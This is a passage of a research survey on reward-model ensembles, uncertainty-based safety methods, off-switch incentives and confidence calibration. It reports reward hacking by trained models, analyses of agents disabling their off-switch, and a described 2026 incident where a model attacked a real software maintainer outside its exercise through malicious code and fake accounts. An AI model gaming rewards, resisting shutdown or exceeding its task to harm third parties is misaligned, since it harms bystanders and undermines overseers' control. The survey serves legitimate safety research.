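Coste and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of human raters, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of its choices to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, they found no overoptimization when they scored each candidate by the lowest of the five rewards or penalized variance among them. Scoring by the mean led to overoptimization only when some choices had been flipped.

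In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small divergence penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a divergence penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With flipped choices, the variance among members grew about 2.5 times when the language model trained on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This is good evidence that ordinary training moves a language model towards answers its reward models disagree about.

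In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) saved memory by building their reward ensemble from low-rank adapters on one model. Ordinary adapters were too alike, and their disagreement rose early in training and then did little to separate good answers from overoptimized ones. The researchers therefore added a training term that makes the adapters differ more. On a summarization task, a language model trained on the mean reward from these more diverse adapters still overoptimized, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean prevented this.

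Eisenstein and colleagues got less favourable results. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on both tasks where the researchers trained them on human preferences, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

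On Reddit posts, summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five that were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. The rule for combining scores mattered little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, so most of the gain came from averaging rather than from penalising disagreement.

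Some reward hacking survived even in the separately pretrained ensembles:

- About 8% of the answers in the human comparisons of a chat assistant were lists. After training, this rose to roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Every member of the ensemble favoured these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models make the same mistakes on answers far from their training data. The models then disagree little, so penalising disagreement has little effect.

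### Errors that all the members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this weakness mathematically. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average of $J$ members then has a variance of

$$\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho$$

With $\rho=0.6$, the variance of the averaged error is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 for five members and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.608 for fifty. This is because each member's error has a shared part with variance 0.6 and an individual part with variance 0.4. Averaging divides the variance of the individual part by the number of members but doesn't change the shared part.

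The members disagree only because of their individual errors, so the expected variance of their scores is $\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$.

| Members | Error left after averaging | Disagreement | Error left if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.392 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The error left after averaging and the disagreement among members always add up to 1, so disagreement equals the error that averaging removes. If the correlation among five members rises from 0.6 to 0.9, disagreement falls from 0.32 to 0.08, which a developer could mistake for a sign of safety, but the remaining error rises from 0.68 to 0.92.

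This calculation assumes that the size of each member's error is fixed. If shared and individual errors both grow on unusual answers, disagreement between members is still a useful warning, which may be why the penalties worked for Coste and colleagues.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by all its members, however many there are. If five reward models all overrate lists by 1 point, their scores are identical to those of five accurate models in a world where lists really are 1 point better.

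A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some of today's models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges based on weaker open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

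Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and so do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other.

### Why a wider search makes it worse

A system that compares more candidates has more chances to find one that the whole ensemble overrates. If $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's average error and $K$ the number of candidates, Afrin and Shihab show that the winner's score is too high by at most

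$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

on average, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. This assumes that very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.6 and 1,000 candidates, the limit is 3.07 for five members and 2.90 for fifty, in standard deviations of a single member's error. Searching about 2,300 candidates instead of 1,000 brings the limit for fifty members back to 3.07, so slightly more than doubling the search cancels the benefit of ten times as many reward models. With independent errors, the limit for fifty members and 1,000 candidates would be only 0.53.

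Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning. If $n$ reward models are drawn independently from a training process whose errors average to zero on every answer, then a language model trained on their mean approaches the quality of one trained on the true reward as $n$ grows. The upper bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling $n$ halves the bound. If the training process is biased, the language model instead approaches the one that the biased scores would produce.

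This explains why ensembles help but don't fully solve the problem. However, the limit can be very loose when the divergence penalty is weak, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally. The errors also don't average to zero in the list example, where every new reward model is likely to learn the same preference.

### Checking against something outside the ensemble

Detecting an error shared by all the ensemble's members requires information from outside the ensemble, such as careful human judgements or mathematics problems with known answers. Comparing the ensemble's scores with trusted scores from these sources measures its average error, including the shared part.

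The outside score may be noisy too. If its error has a variance of 0.3, the error variance of the five-member average appears to be 0.98 instead of its true value of 0.68. The disagreement among the members does not change, so the extra 0.3 looks exactly like shared error. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside scores whose errors are independent. For each answer, they multiply the ensemble's difference from one score by its difference from the other. Averaging these products over many answers cancels the noise and recovers 0.68.

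Suitable pairs of reward models are hard to find. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where there is usually no exact answer to check against. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee on the remaining error and tested it on real mathematics answers. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was too loose to be informative, and making it useful would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

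A separate judge can miss reward hacking if it was trained on the same preference data as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their language models with both a larger reward model trained on the same data and a general language model not trained on them. The general language model detected more reward hacking.

### Good answers that look unfamiliar

The penalty also suppresses good answers. In the earlier example, four reward models gave the unusual answer an average of 3.25 and the fifth gave it −1. Choosing the ordinary answer, which scored 2, loses 1.25 points if the four are right and gains 3 points if the fifth is right. The ordinary answer is therefore the better choice only if the fifth model is right more than 29% of the time.

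The mean gives the dissenting model a weight of 20%, so the unusual answer scores higher. But a search for high scores tends to find answers that most of the members overrate, so the dissenting model is more likely to be right about these answers than about a randomly chosen one. A developer can find out whether its chance of being right exceeds 29% only by checking a sample of such answers.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty limits unfamiliar outputs whether they are good or bad, and may be too conservative about good answers that are only slightly unusual. Afrin and Shihab compared penalties with a plain mean and found no clear benefit. With five reward models and 32 candidates per problem, the minimum score and the uncertainty penalty each selected a correct answer for 13 of 120 mathematics problems, and the mean did so for 12. Roughly 40% of the problems had at least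 one correct candidate, so all three rules selected a wrong answer for most of the problems that had a correct one.

Yu and colleagues penalise unfamiliarity directly instead of using disagreement. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the answer's score. This can lower the score of an answer that a whole ensemble would overrate. With 512 candidates, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on the grade-school problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the hard reasoning tasks.

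But on the hard tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did even better, at 22.1%. The penalty helped there mainly because the reward model was so unreliable, so the result is little evidence of how much the penalty hurts when the reward model can recognize a good unusual answer. The penalty would probably also fail to correct the preference for lists, since a single list is not unusual.

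Developers can avoid estimating uncertainty by limiting how far the language model moves from the original. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the safe distance, measured by the divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons raise the safe divergence by about 2.3, whatever the starting number. Such a limit applies equally to unusual answers that the reward model judges accurately and to those it misjudges. Yu and colleagues criticize one version of it for blocking better answers that are only slightly unusual.

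## Whether safe behaviour requires knowing one's own ignorance

A penalty on uncertain rewards works during training, but once an AI agent is booking flights or changing software, it also needs a way to avoid harmful actions in situations nobody tested. Researchers have argued that an agent that could estimate its own ignorance could try new actions safely, would have a reason to let people stop it, and could limit the probability that it causes harm.

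### Trying only what passes a pessimistic test

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) consider a system that must find the best of many options without ever choosing a bad one. One of their applications is electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some settings help and others hurt.

They start from the fact that nobody knows in advance which settings are safe. The system can learn about a setting only by trying it or a similar one, and an estimate that looks acceptable may be wrong if it rests on little data. The system should therefore try a setting only if its lowest plausible value is still acceptable.

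Their method, SafeOpt, gives each option $x$ an estimated value $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The lowest plausible value is $\ell(x)=\mu(x)-k\sigma(x)$, where $k$ sets the level of caution. SafeOpt also assumes that similar options have similar values, which differ by at most $L$ for each unit of distance $d$ between them. It may try a new option $x'$ if some permitted option $x$ satisfies

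$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$$

where $h$ is the safety limit.

Suppose a system must keep a patient's average comfort at 5 points or more, and average comfort differs by at most 1 point between neighbouring settings. Trials at setting 3 show that average comfort there is between 7 and 9. It must then be at least 6 at setting 4 and at least 5 at setting 5, but it could be as low as 4 at setting 6, so the system is not allowed to try setting 6. Further trials at setting 3 narrow the range there to between 8 and 8.4. Average comfort at setting 6 must then be at least 5, so the system is allowed to try it.

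A system can use the same uncertainty estimate to explore, by adding it to the predicted value, or to be cautious, by subtracting it. Suppose a familiar setting has an estimated comfort of 6 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and an unfamiliar one has 6.5 with an uncertainty of 1.5. With $k=2$, adding $k$ times the uncertainty gives 6.4 and 9.5, so a system that explores without a safety limit would try the unfamiliar setting. Subtracting it gives 5.6 and 3.5, so a minimum of 5 would rule that setting out. SafeOpt subtracts the uncertainty to decide which options it may try. It then tries the most uncertain of the permitted options that could be the best or could help extend the permitted set.

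SafeOpt's $\sigma$ covers only epistemic uncertainty, here the uncertainty about a patient's average comfort at a given setting. Total uncertainty would also include the variation from session to session, which no number of trials removes. The range would then stop narrowing, and the permitted set would stop growing. But the guarantee also covers only average comfort. If a single painful session were unacceptable, the limit would have to allow for the variation between sessions too.

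Sui and colleagues prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, every option SafeOpt tries meets the safety limit, and that it eventually finds one nearly as good as the best it can safely reach. SafeOpt may never find the best setting overall if that setting lies beyond a range of painful ones.

The main objection is that the guarantee depends on facts the system cannot safely check. Someone has to supply a safe starting point, a value for $L$ and a suitable $k$. If comfort can fall by 2 points per setting instead of 1, comfort at setting 6 could be as low as 2 when the system first tries it. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that the method assumes a suitable scaling factor for its uncertainty, and that some popular variants classify settings as safe without using $L$.

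In a narrow field, engineers can answer this objection with measurements and cautious values, although very cautious values make learning much slower. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses a version of the method to tune network coverage. This answer is weaker for a language-model agent, because it is hard to define which actions are similar. A command that deletes a scratch file may differ by one word from one that deletes the only copy of a contract.

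*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent that draws too broad a lesson from a harmless action. A user asks the agent to delete a to-do file and, when it asks for confirmation, tells it to go ahead without asking. The agent saves a note that the user prefers no confirmation prompts. Its next task is to cancel an appointment that looks like a duplicate, and it could compare the two records first. Permission to delete one file is little evidence that the agent can safely skip that comparison.

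### Why an uncertain agent might let people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives a different argument, based on ignorance of what people want. The agent's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. The person has a better idea and will stop the agent if its plan is bad, so the agent can better achieve its goal by letting the person decide.

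In their game, the agent is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off.

Suppose the agent is considering selling the person's old car. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the person would be glad, with a value of 10, and a 20% chance that they are attached to the car, with a value of −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent waits, the person allows the sale only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The gain over the better of the other two choices is

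$$\Delta=\min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\big\}$$

which is the smaller of 8 and 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is never negative when the person always chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The gain from waiting comes from epistemic uncertainty. If the value of the sale instead depended on a coin toss after the sale, the person would know no more about it than the agent. The person would allow the sale because its expected value is 4, so waiting would gain nothing, even though the total uncertainty about the result would be the same.

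One objection is that the incentive to wait fades as the agent learns. People also make mistakes, so waiting for their decision can lead to a worse outcome. The table shows the expected values for several levels of doubt, with a person who always chooses correctly and with one who chooses wrongly 10% of the time.

| Agent's probability that the sale is bad | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time |
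|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With the fallible judge, the agent prefers to act without asking once its doubt falls below about 5.3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

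If the agent's confidence is justified, losing the incentive does little harm, because there is little to correct. Unjustified confidence is dangerous because it makes the agent hardest to correct when correction would help most. Suppose the agent believes that the chance of a bad sale is 1% when the evidence supports 20%. It sells the car at once, and the real expected value is 4, compared with 6.8 if it had asked the fallible judge.

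Making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants is a poor solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced this value more sharply when the agent had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a very uncertain agent would keep waiting for instructions and be of little use.

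The argument also fails if the agent's model of people is wrong. An agent that overestimates how often people make mistakes will bypass them too soon. Even a rational person may stop a good action if they cannot see what the agent sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that this can give an agent new reasons to disable its switch. For instance, the agent may have checked the car's buyer thoroughly but know that the owner, who hasn't seen the check, would refuse the sale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

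All these objections arise because the agent lets people stop it only when it calculates that this is the better choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a stricter requirement, under which an agent should neither block nor cause its own shutdown and its preferences about shutdown should be independent of its other preferences. Uncertainty about what people want gives an agent a reason to accept correction, but not a strong enough one to meet this requirement.

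### A limit on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that checks each action before an agent carries it out. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is right. A majority vote could approve a dangerous action if the member with the right theory is in the minority. But if every member considers the action safe, the one with the right theory does too.

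The argument assumes that the true theory is among those considered and that the data will rarely make it look very implausible. If so, the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory is an upper bound on the true probability. The guardrail blocks an action when this bound is above a limit.

The guardrail selects the theories that are plausible enough by ranking them from highest to lowest weight given the data. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder on a company's server and there are four theories about the folder.

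| Theory | Weight | Fraction of combined weight so far | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an old copy | 0.70 | 1 | 1% |
| It holds temporary files | 0.20 | 0.22 | 2% |
| Another team still uses it | 0.08 | 0.08 | 30% |
| It is the only backup | 0.02 | 0.02 | 90% |

The average probability of harm is 5.3%, so a guardrail that applied a 10% limit to the average would allow the deletion. With $\alpha=0.05$, the cautious guardrail keeps the first three theories and blocks the deletion, because the highest probability among them is 30%. With $\alpha=0.1$, it keeps only two theories and allows the deletion.

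The guarantee requires a much smaller $\alpha$. Let $\delta$ be the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Unlucky new data can make the true theory look less plausible, but the chance that its weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting weight is at most $\delta$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than that product, the guardrail keeps the true theory as long as the theory's weight stays above the product. Suppose the theory that another team uses the folder is true and had a starting weight of 0.1. For a 95% guarantee, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the guardrail would keep all four theories, including the one that gives a 90% chance of harm.

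The main practical objection is that with thousands of theories, each starts with a tiny weight, so $\alpha$ has to be even smaller, and some remaining theory will probably predict harm from almost anything. Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten options and 1,024 possible settings of a hidden code that determined the rewards. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the game, so high-reward options also tended to be dangerous.

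With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a large $\alpha$, it rejected few options and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average probability of harm, sometimes doing better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. This is weak evidence that a guardrail needs to estimate epistemic uncertainty separately, since the average mixes both kinds of uncertainty. A developer could also make the simpler guardrail stricter by lowering its limit. In the folder example, a 5% limit on the average would have blocked the deletion.

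Unlike an average, the bound still gives a guarantee about the true probability when most of the weight is on wrong theories. But it limits only the risk of each action, and the total risk can grow over many actions. A 10% chance of an explosion at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Keeping several theories can also help prevent tampering with records. Suppose one theory defines harm as actual damage, while another defines it as damage that appears in the records. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories, just as ordinary training data do not reveal Young's hidden bit. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail keeps both. If the theory about actual damage also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block a first attempt to tamper.

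The bound assumes that the true theory has some weight from the start, that the guardrail can calculate the weights, and that somebody can specify what counts as harm. Calculating the weights for a system as large as a language model is an open problem. In 2025, Bengio and other researchers proposed a *Scientist AI*, a non-agentic system that would form theories and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It could act as the guardrail for a separate agent by estimating the probability of harm under its theories and blocking actions above a limit. With no task of its own to finish, it would have less reason to judge a risky plan favourably. The agent could still learn to find actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, just as language models learn to exploit errors in reward models.

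### Agents that pause before acting

Pausing when unsure is an old idea in dialogue systems. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) recounts that earlier systems tracked the probability of each interpretation of a user's request, and asked for confirmation when confirming had a higher expected reward than acting. Current voice agents have largely dropped this approach.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent scores how incomplete the user's request is, from 0 to 1, and separately states its confidence in its next action. If the incompleteness score reaches a threshold, the agent must ask a question. Under its prompt, the agent should give a low score when a real user would be satisfied with any valid option, as with a request for a cat's name, and a high score when they would not, as with a flight booking with no date. The score therefore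 targets uncertainty that the user can remove. But it is the model's own judgement, so a model that confidently misreads a request will not ask.

*ReDAct* (2026) uses a small model for most steps and measures the uncertainty of each action it proposes. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a larger model reasons about the step from scratch and chooses the action. This makes sense when the larger model has information the small one lacks. However, it doesn't help if both models lack the same fact, and it wastes a call to the larger model if the small one is uncertain only because two actions are equally good.

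A third design uses the type of action, rather than a measured level of doubt, to decide when the agent must check its work. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), the system holds back an action that would change something and gives the agent a list of reasons why the action might be wrong. The agent has to settle each one with evidence from earlier observations or from new checks that change nothing. The system releases the action or has the agent write a replacement only after every reason is settled. For example, an agent about to cancel a flight, however confident, could first check whether the replacement flight has a free seat.

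The order matters because, as Liu and colleagues point out, explaining an irreversible action afterwards cannot undo it. But a pause helps only if the agent takes account of what it finds, which the agents in their tests often failed to do.

### An attack the model could recognize as harmful

An incident in July 2026 shows that a model's behaviour can differ greatly from what it is able to report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as an exercise. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attack caused no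 real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

Ignorance is a possible explanation for the attack, because Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its work so far to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

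If ignorance had caused the attack, giving the model facts about who would be harmed should have prevented it. With about four of these facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

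Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

A defender of the ignorance explanation could reply that answering a question differs from carrying out a task, and that Mythos 5 may have been sincerely mistaken while it worked. Its reasoning gives this some support. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have such files. It also sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial.

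Every clearly invalid justification that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. They suggest that the model engaged in *motivated reasoning*, reaching conclusions partly because they would let it finish its task. Training that rewards completed tasks may have encouraged this, but the researchers knew too little about the training to test the idea. Anthropic found a similar bias in other incidents, along with what it calls recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

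If this is right, an uncertainty estimate based on the model's reasoning would have failed when it was most needed, because that reasoning had already removed the doubt. A separate guardrail might have done better, since even a 95% probability that the maintainer was simulated leaves a 5% probability of attacking a real person, far above any sensible limit. But asking Mythos 5 would not have been a reliable guardrail in the original incident, because the model usually identified the harm only after the researchers had added several facts.

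The researchers then ran a broader simulated test with 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Several models that held back mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, while Mythos 5, when it stopped, mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Some later Anthropic models attacked rarely or never, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret.

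All these results come from simulated cybersecurity exercises, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. The edited summaries also contained some contradictions, which Mythos 5 noticed. The experiment is still good evidence that knowing about the harm would not have been enough to stop the model, but these limitations mean it does not prove that the model knew it was causing harm during the original attack.

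### Fixed limits and the cost of asking

An agent that can estimate its own ignorance may still behave unsafely, because it can have the relevant knowledge and act against it. A particular harm can also be prevented without such an estimate. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer, whatever it believed about the exercise. The attack was also outside the task even if the maintainer had been simulated, so an agent that kept to its instructions would not have needed to determine whether the maintainer was real.

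Fixed limits take up a lot of human time when an agent has a lot of work to do. Suppose an agent takes 200 irreversible actions a day, four of which would be mistakes. A person who approves every action has to review all 200. If an uncertainty estimate flags 20 actions, including all four mistakes, the person reviews only those 20. But if the agent is confidently wrong about one of the four, skipping the other 180 reviews lets through an irreversible mistake every day. That might be acceptable for deleted calendar entries, but not for bank transfers.

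The estimate is helpful in this use, but total uncertainty may be enough if most doubtful actions are doubtful because information is missing. The case for needing a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty is strongest when an agent must go beyond the actions people have approved and nobody is available to check the new ones. To do this safely, the agent needs to know which results it has learned enough about to predict. An estimate of total uncertainty would not show this, because it also includes random variation in the results.

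## Telling people how sure the model is

A language model could tell a user three things about an uncertain answer: how likely it is to be right, whether the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge or from chance in the world, and what would settle the question. Suppose a chatbot answers that a medieval bishop came from Lyon. It could add that this answer has a 60% chance of being right, that it hasn't reliably learned the bishop's birthplace, and that the records of his diocese probably list where he was born. If it predicts heads for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it also has a 60% chance of being right, but the uncertainty comes from the coin toss, and nothing will settle the question before the toss.

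Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of the uncertainty may not matter when a decision is forced, so the number is enough for someone who has to act on the answer at once. The other two facts matter to someone who could check a source, ask an expert or wait.

Users can often tell from the question what kind of uncertainty an answer involves. They already know, for example, that a coin toss is random. But a patient who reads that a drug has a 30% chance of causing headaches can't tell whether 30% of patients in large trials got them or whether the figure comes from a few small trials that disagree. Better research could substantially change the number only in the second case.

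### "80% sure" and "an 80% chance"

*Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) proposes that English speakers mark the difference by saying "I am 80% sure" mainly about things someone could know, and "there is an 80% chance" mainly about things that seem random. For example, "I am 75% sure that the Amazon is longer than the Nile" sounds natural, but "I am 75% sure that a fair coin will land heads at least once ..." sounds odd, even though 75% is the correct probability.

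Researchers collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from two years of *New York Times* articles. Of these, 361 used *sure*, *confident* or *certain*, and 604 used *chance*, *likely*, *likelihood* or *probability*. Two coders who did not know the hypothesis judged whether each doubt seemed to come from the speaker's lack of knowledge or from the outside world. The first group of words appeared in 62% of the statements whose doubt was judged to come from lack of knowledge, and the second group appeared in 73% of the rest. The researchers tried all 31 ways of dividing the words into two groups, and their division fitted the data best.

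Listeners notice the difference too. In one experiment, students read pairs of statements that gave the same probability for the same event, such as being "70% sure" of winning a poker tournament and seeing "a 70% chance" of it. They guessed which speaker had a particular reason in mind. On average, their guesses agreed with the researchers' predictions for 7.8 of 10 reasons, compared with the 5 expected by chance.

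The wording of a question about probability can change how people weigh evidence. In one study, 299 students estimated whether a friend had worn a cap to a lecture the day before. They had a vague or clearer impression of seeing the cap, and they knew how often he wore one. The impression affected their estimates more when they completed the sentence "I am __% sure", and his habits affected them more when they estimated a "chance".

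A chatbot could easily use this convention. Saying it is "50% sure" that *kichwa* means head suggests that the user could find out by checking a dictionary, while saying a coin has "a 50% chance" of landing heads suggests that the outcome can't be known in advance. But the choice of wording is a weak signal. When 154 students chose the more natural wording for various events, each extra point on a seven-point scale of how knowable an event seemed made them only about 3 percentage points more likely to choose "sure". They also tended to choose "sure" for events they thought more probable (75% on average, compared with 53% for "chance"), so a reader may take "sure" as a sign of a higher probability. And the listeners in the poker example compared two statements side by side, whereas a chatbot's user normally sees only one.

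Ülkümen and colleagues note that someone can speak of a 90% chance that they named Turkey's capital correctly, meaning that they are usually right when they feel this confident. A calibrated chatbot's "90%" means the same thing, so "a 90% chance" would be accurate, but it might suggest that the capital of Turkey is a matter of luck.

The choice of words also affects credit and blame. In work that Ülkümen and colleagues describe as unpublished, people thought an executive who had been "70% sure" that sales would rise was more likely to be promoted if right, and fired if wrong, than one who had said there was a "70% chance". A chatbot that always spoke of chances could lead users to blame bad luck for errors caused by its own ignorance.

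### How a model learns to state its confidence

The simplest method is prompting. A developer asks the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 or to give a percentage. These ratings tend to be less accurate than probabilities computed from the model's tokens, according to Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. A common correction is *Platt scaling*, which converts a raw score $Z$ into a probability $P$:

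$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha Z+\beta$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit a set of questions with known answers, often fewer than 100.

Fine-tuning trains the model on examples in which the stated confidence matches how often it answers correctly, such as 70% for a question it gets right in seven of ten samples. Kadavath and colleagues trained an added output to give this number, and a developer can also train the model to write it in its reply. Fine-tuning can also teach phrases such as "most likely", but Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the model's use of these phrases must match how people understand them.

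Reinforcement learning needs a reward that is highest when the model states its confidence honestly. An obvious choice, which adds the stated confidence $p$ for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, can reward overconfidence. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is $(2q-1)p$, so a model with a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by claiming 100% confidence.

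Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use a reward of $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. This is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score, which is $(1-p)^2$ when the answer is right and $p^2$ when it is wrong. The expected reward is

$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2 \;=\; 2pq-p^2 \;=\; q^2-(p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $p=q$, so the model scores highest when it states its true chance of being right. Overstating or understating that chance by the same amount lowers the score equally.

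| Stated confidence | Expected reward if right 30% of the time | Expected reward if right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 100% | −0.40 | 0.60 |

Without the point for a right answer, the reward would be only the negative of the Brier score, and a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the point, that strategy earns 0, while an honest attempt earns $q^2$.

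On factual questions, this training reduced the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. A model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.23. The model scored much worse than that before training and better afterward, so its stated confidence now distinguishes some of its right answers from its wrong ones.

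The reward depends only on the chance that the answer is right, so this training does not encourage the model to distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

### Confident errors under the name "epistemic"

Guo and colleagues use the two standard terms in an unusual way. They define a wrong answer as an epistemic error if the model's stated confidence was above 50%, and as an aleatoric error otherwise. By this definition, training reduced the epistemic share of errors from 92.4% to 34.9%. The share of errors with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. (They also describe having a language model classify the errors by reading the reasoning and ignoring the stated confidence, which is a different criterion.)

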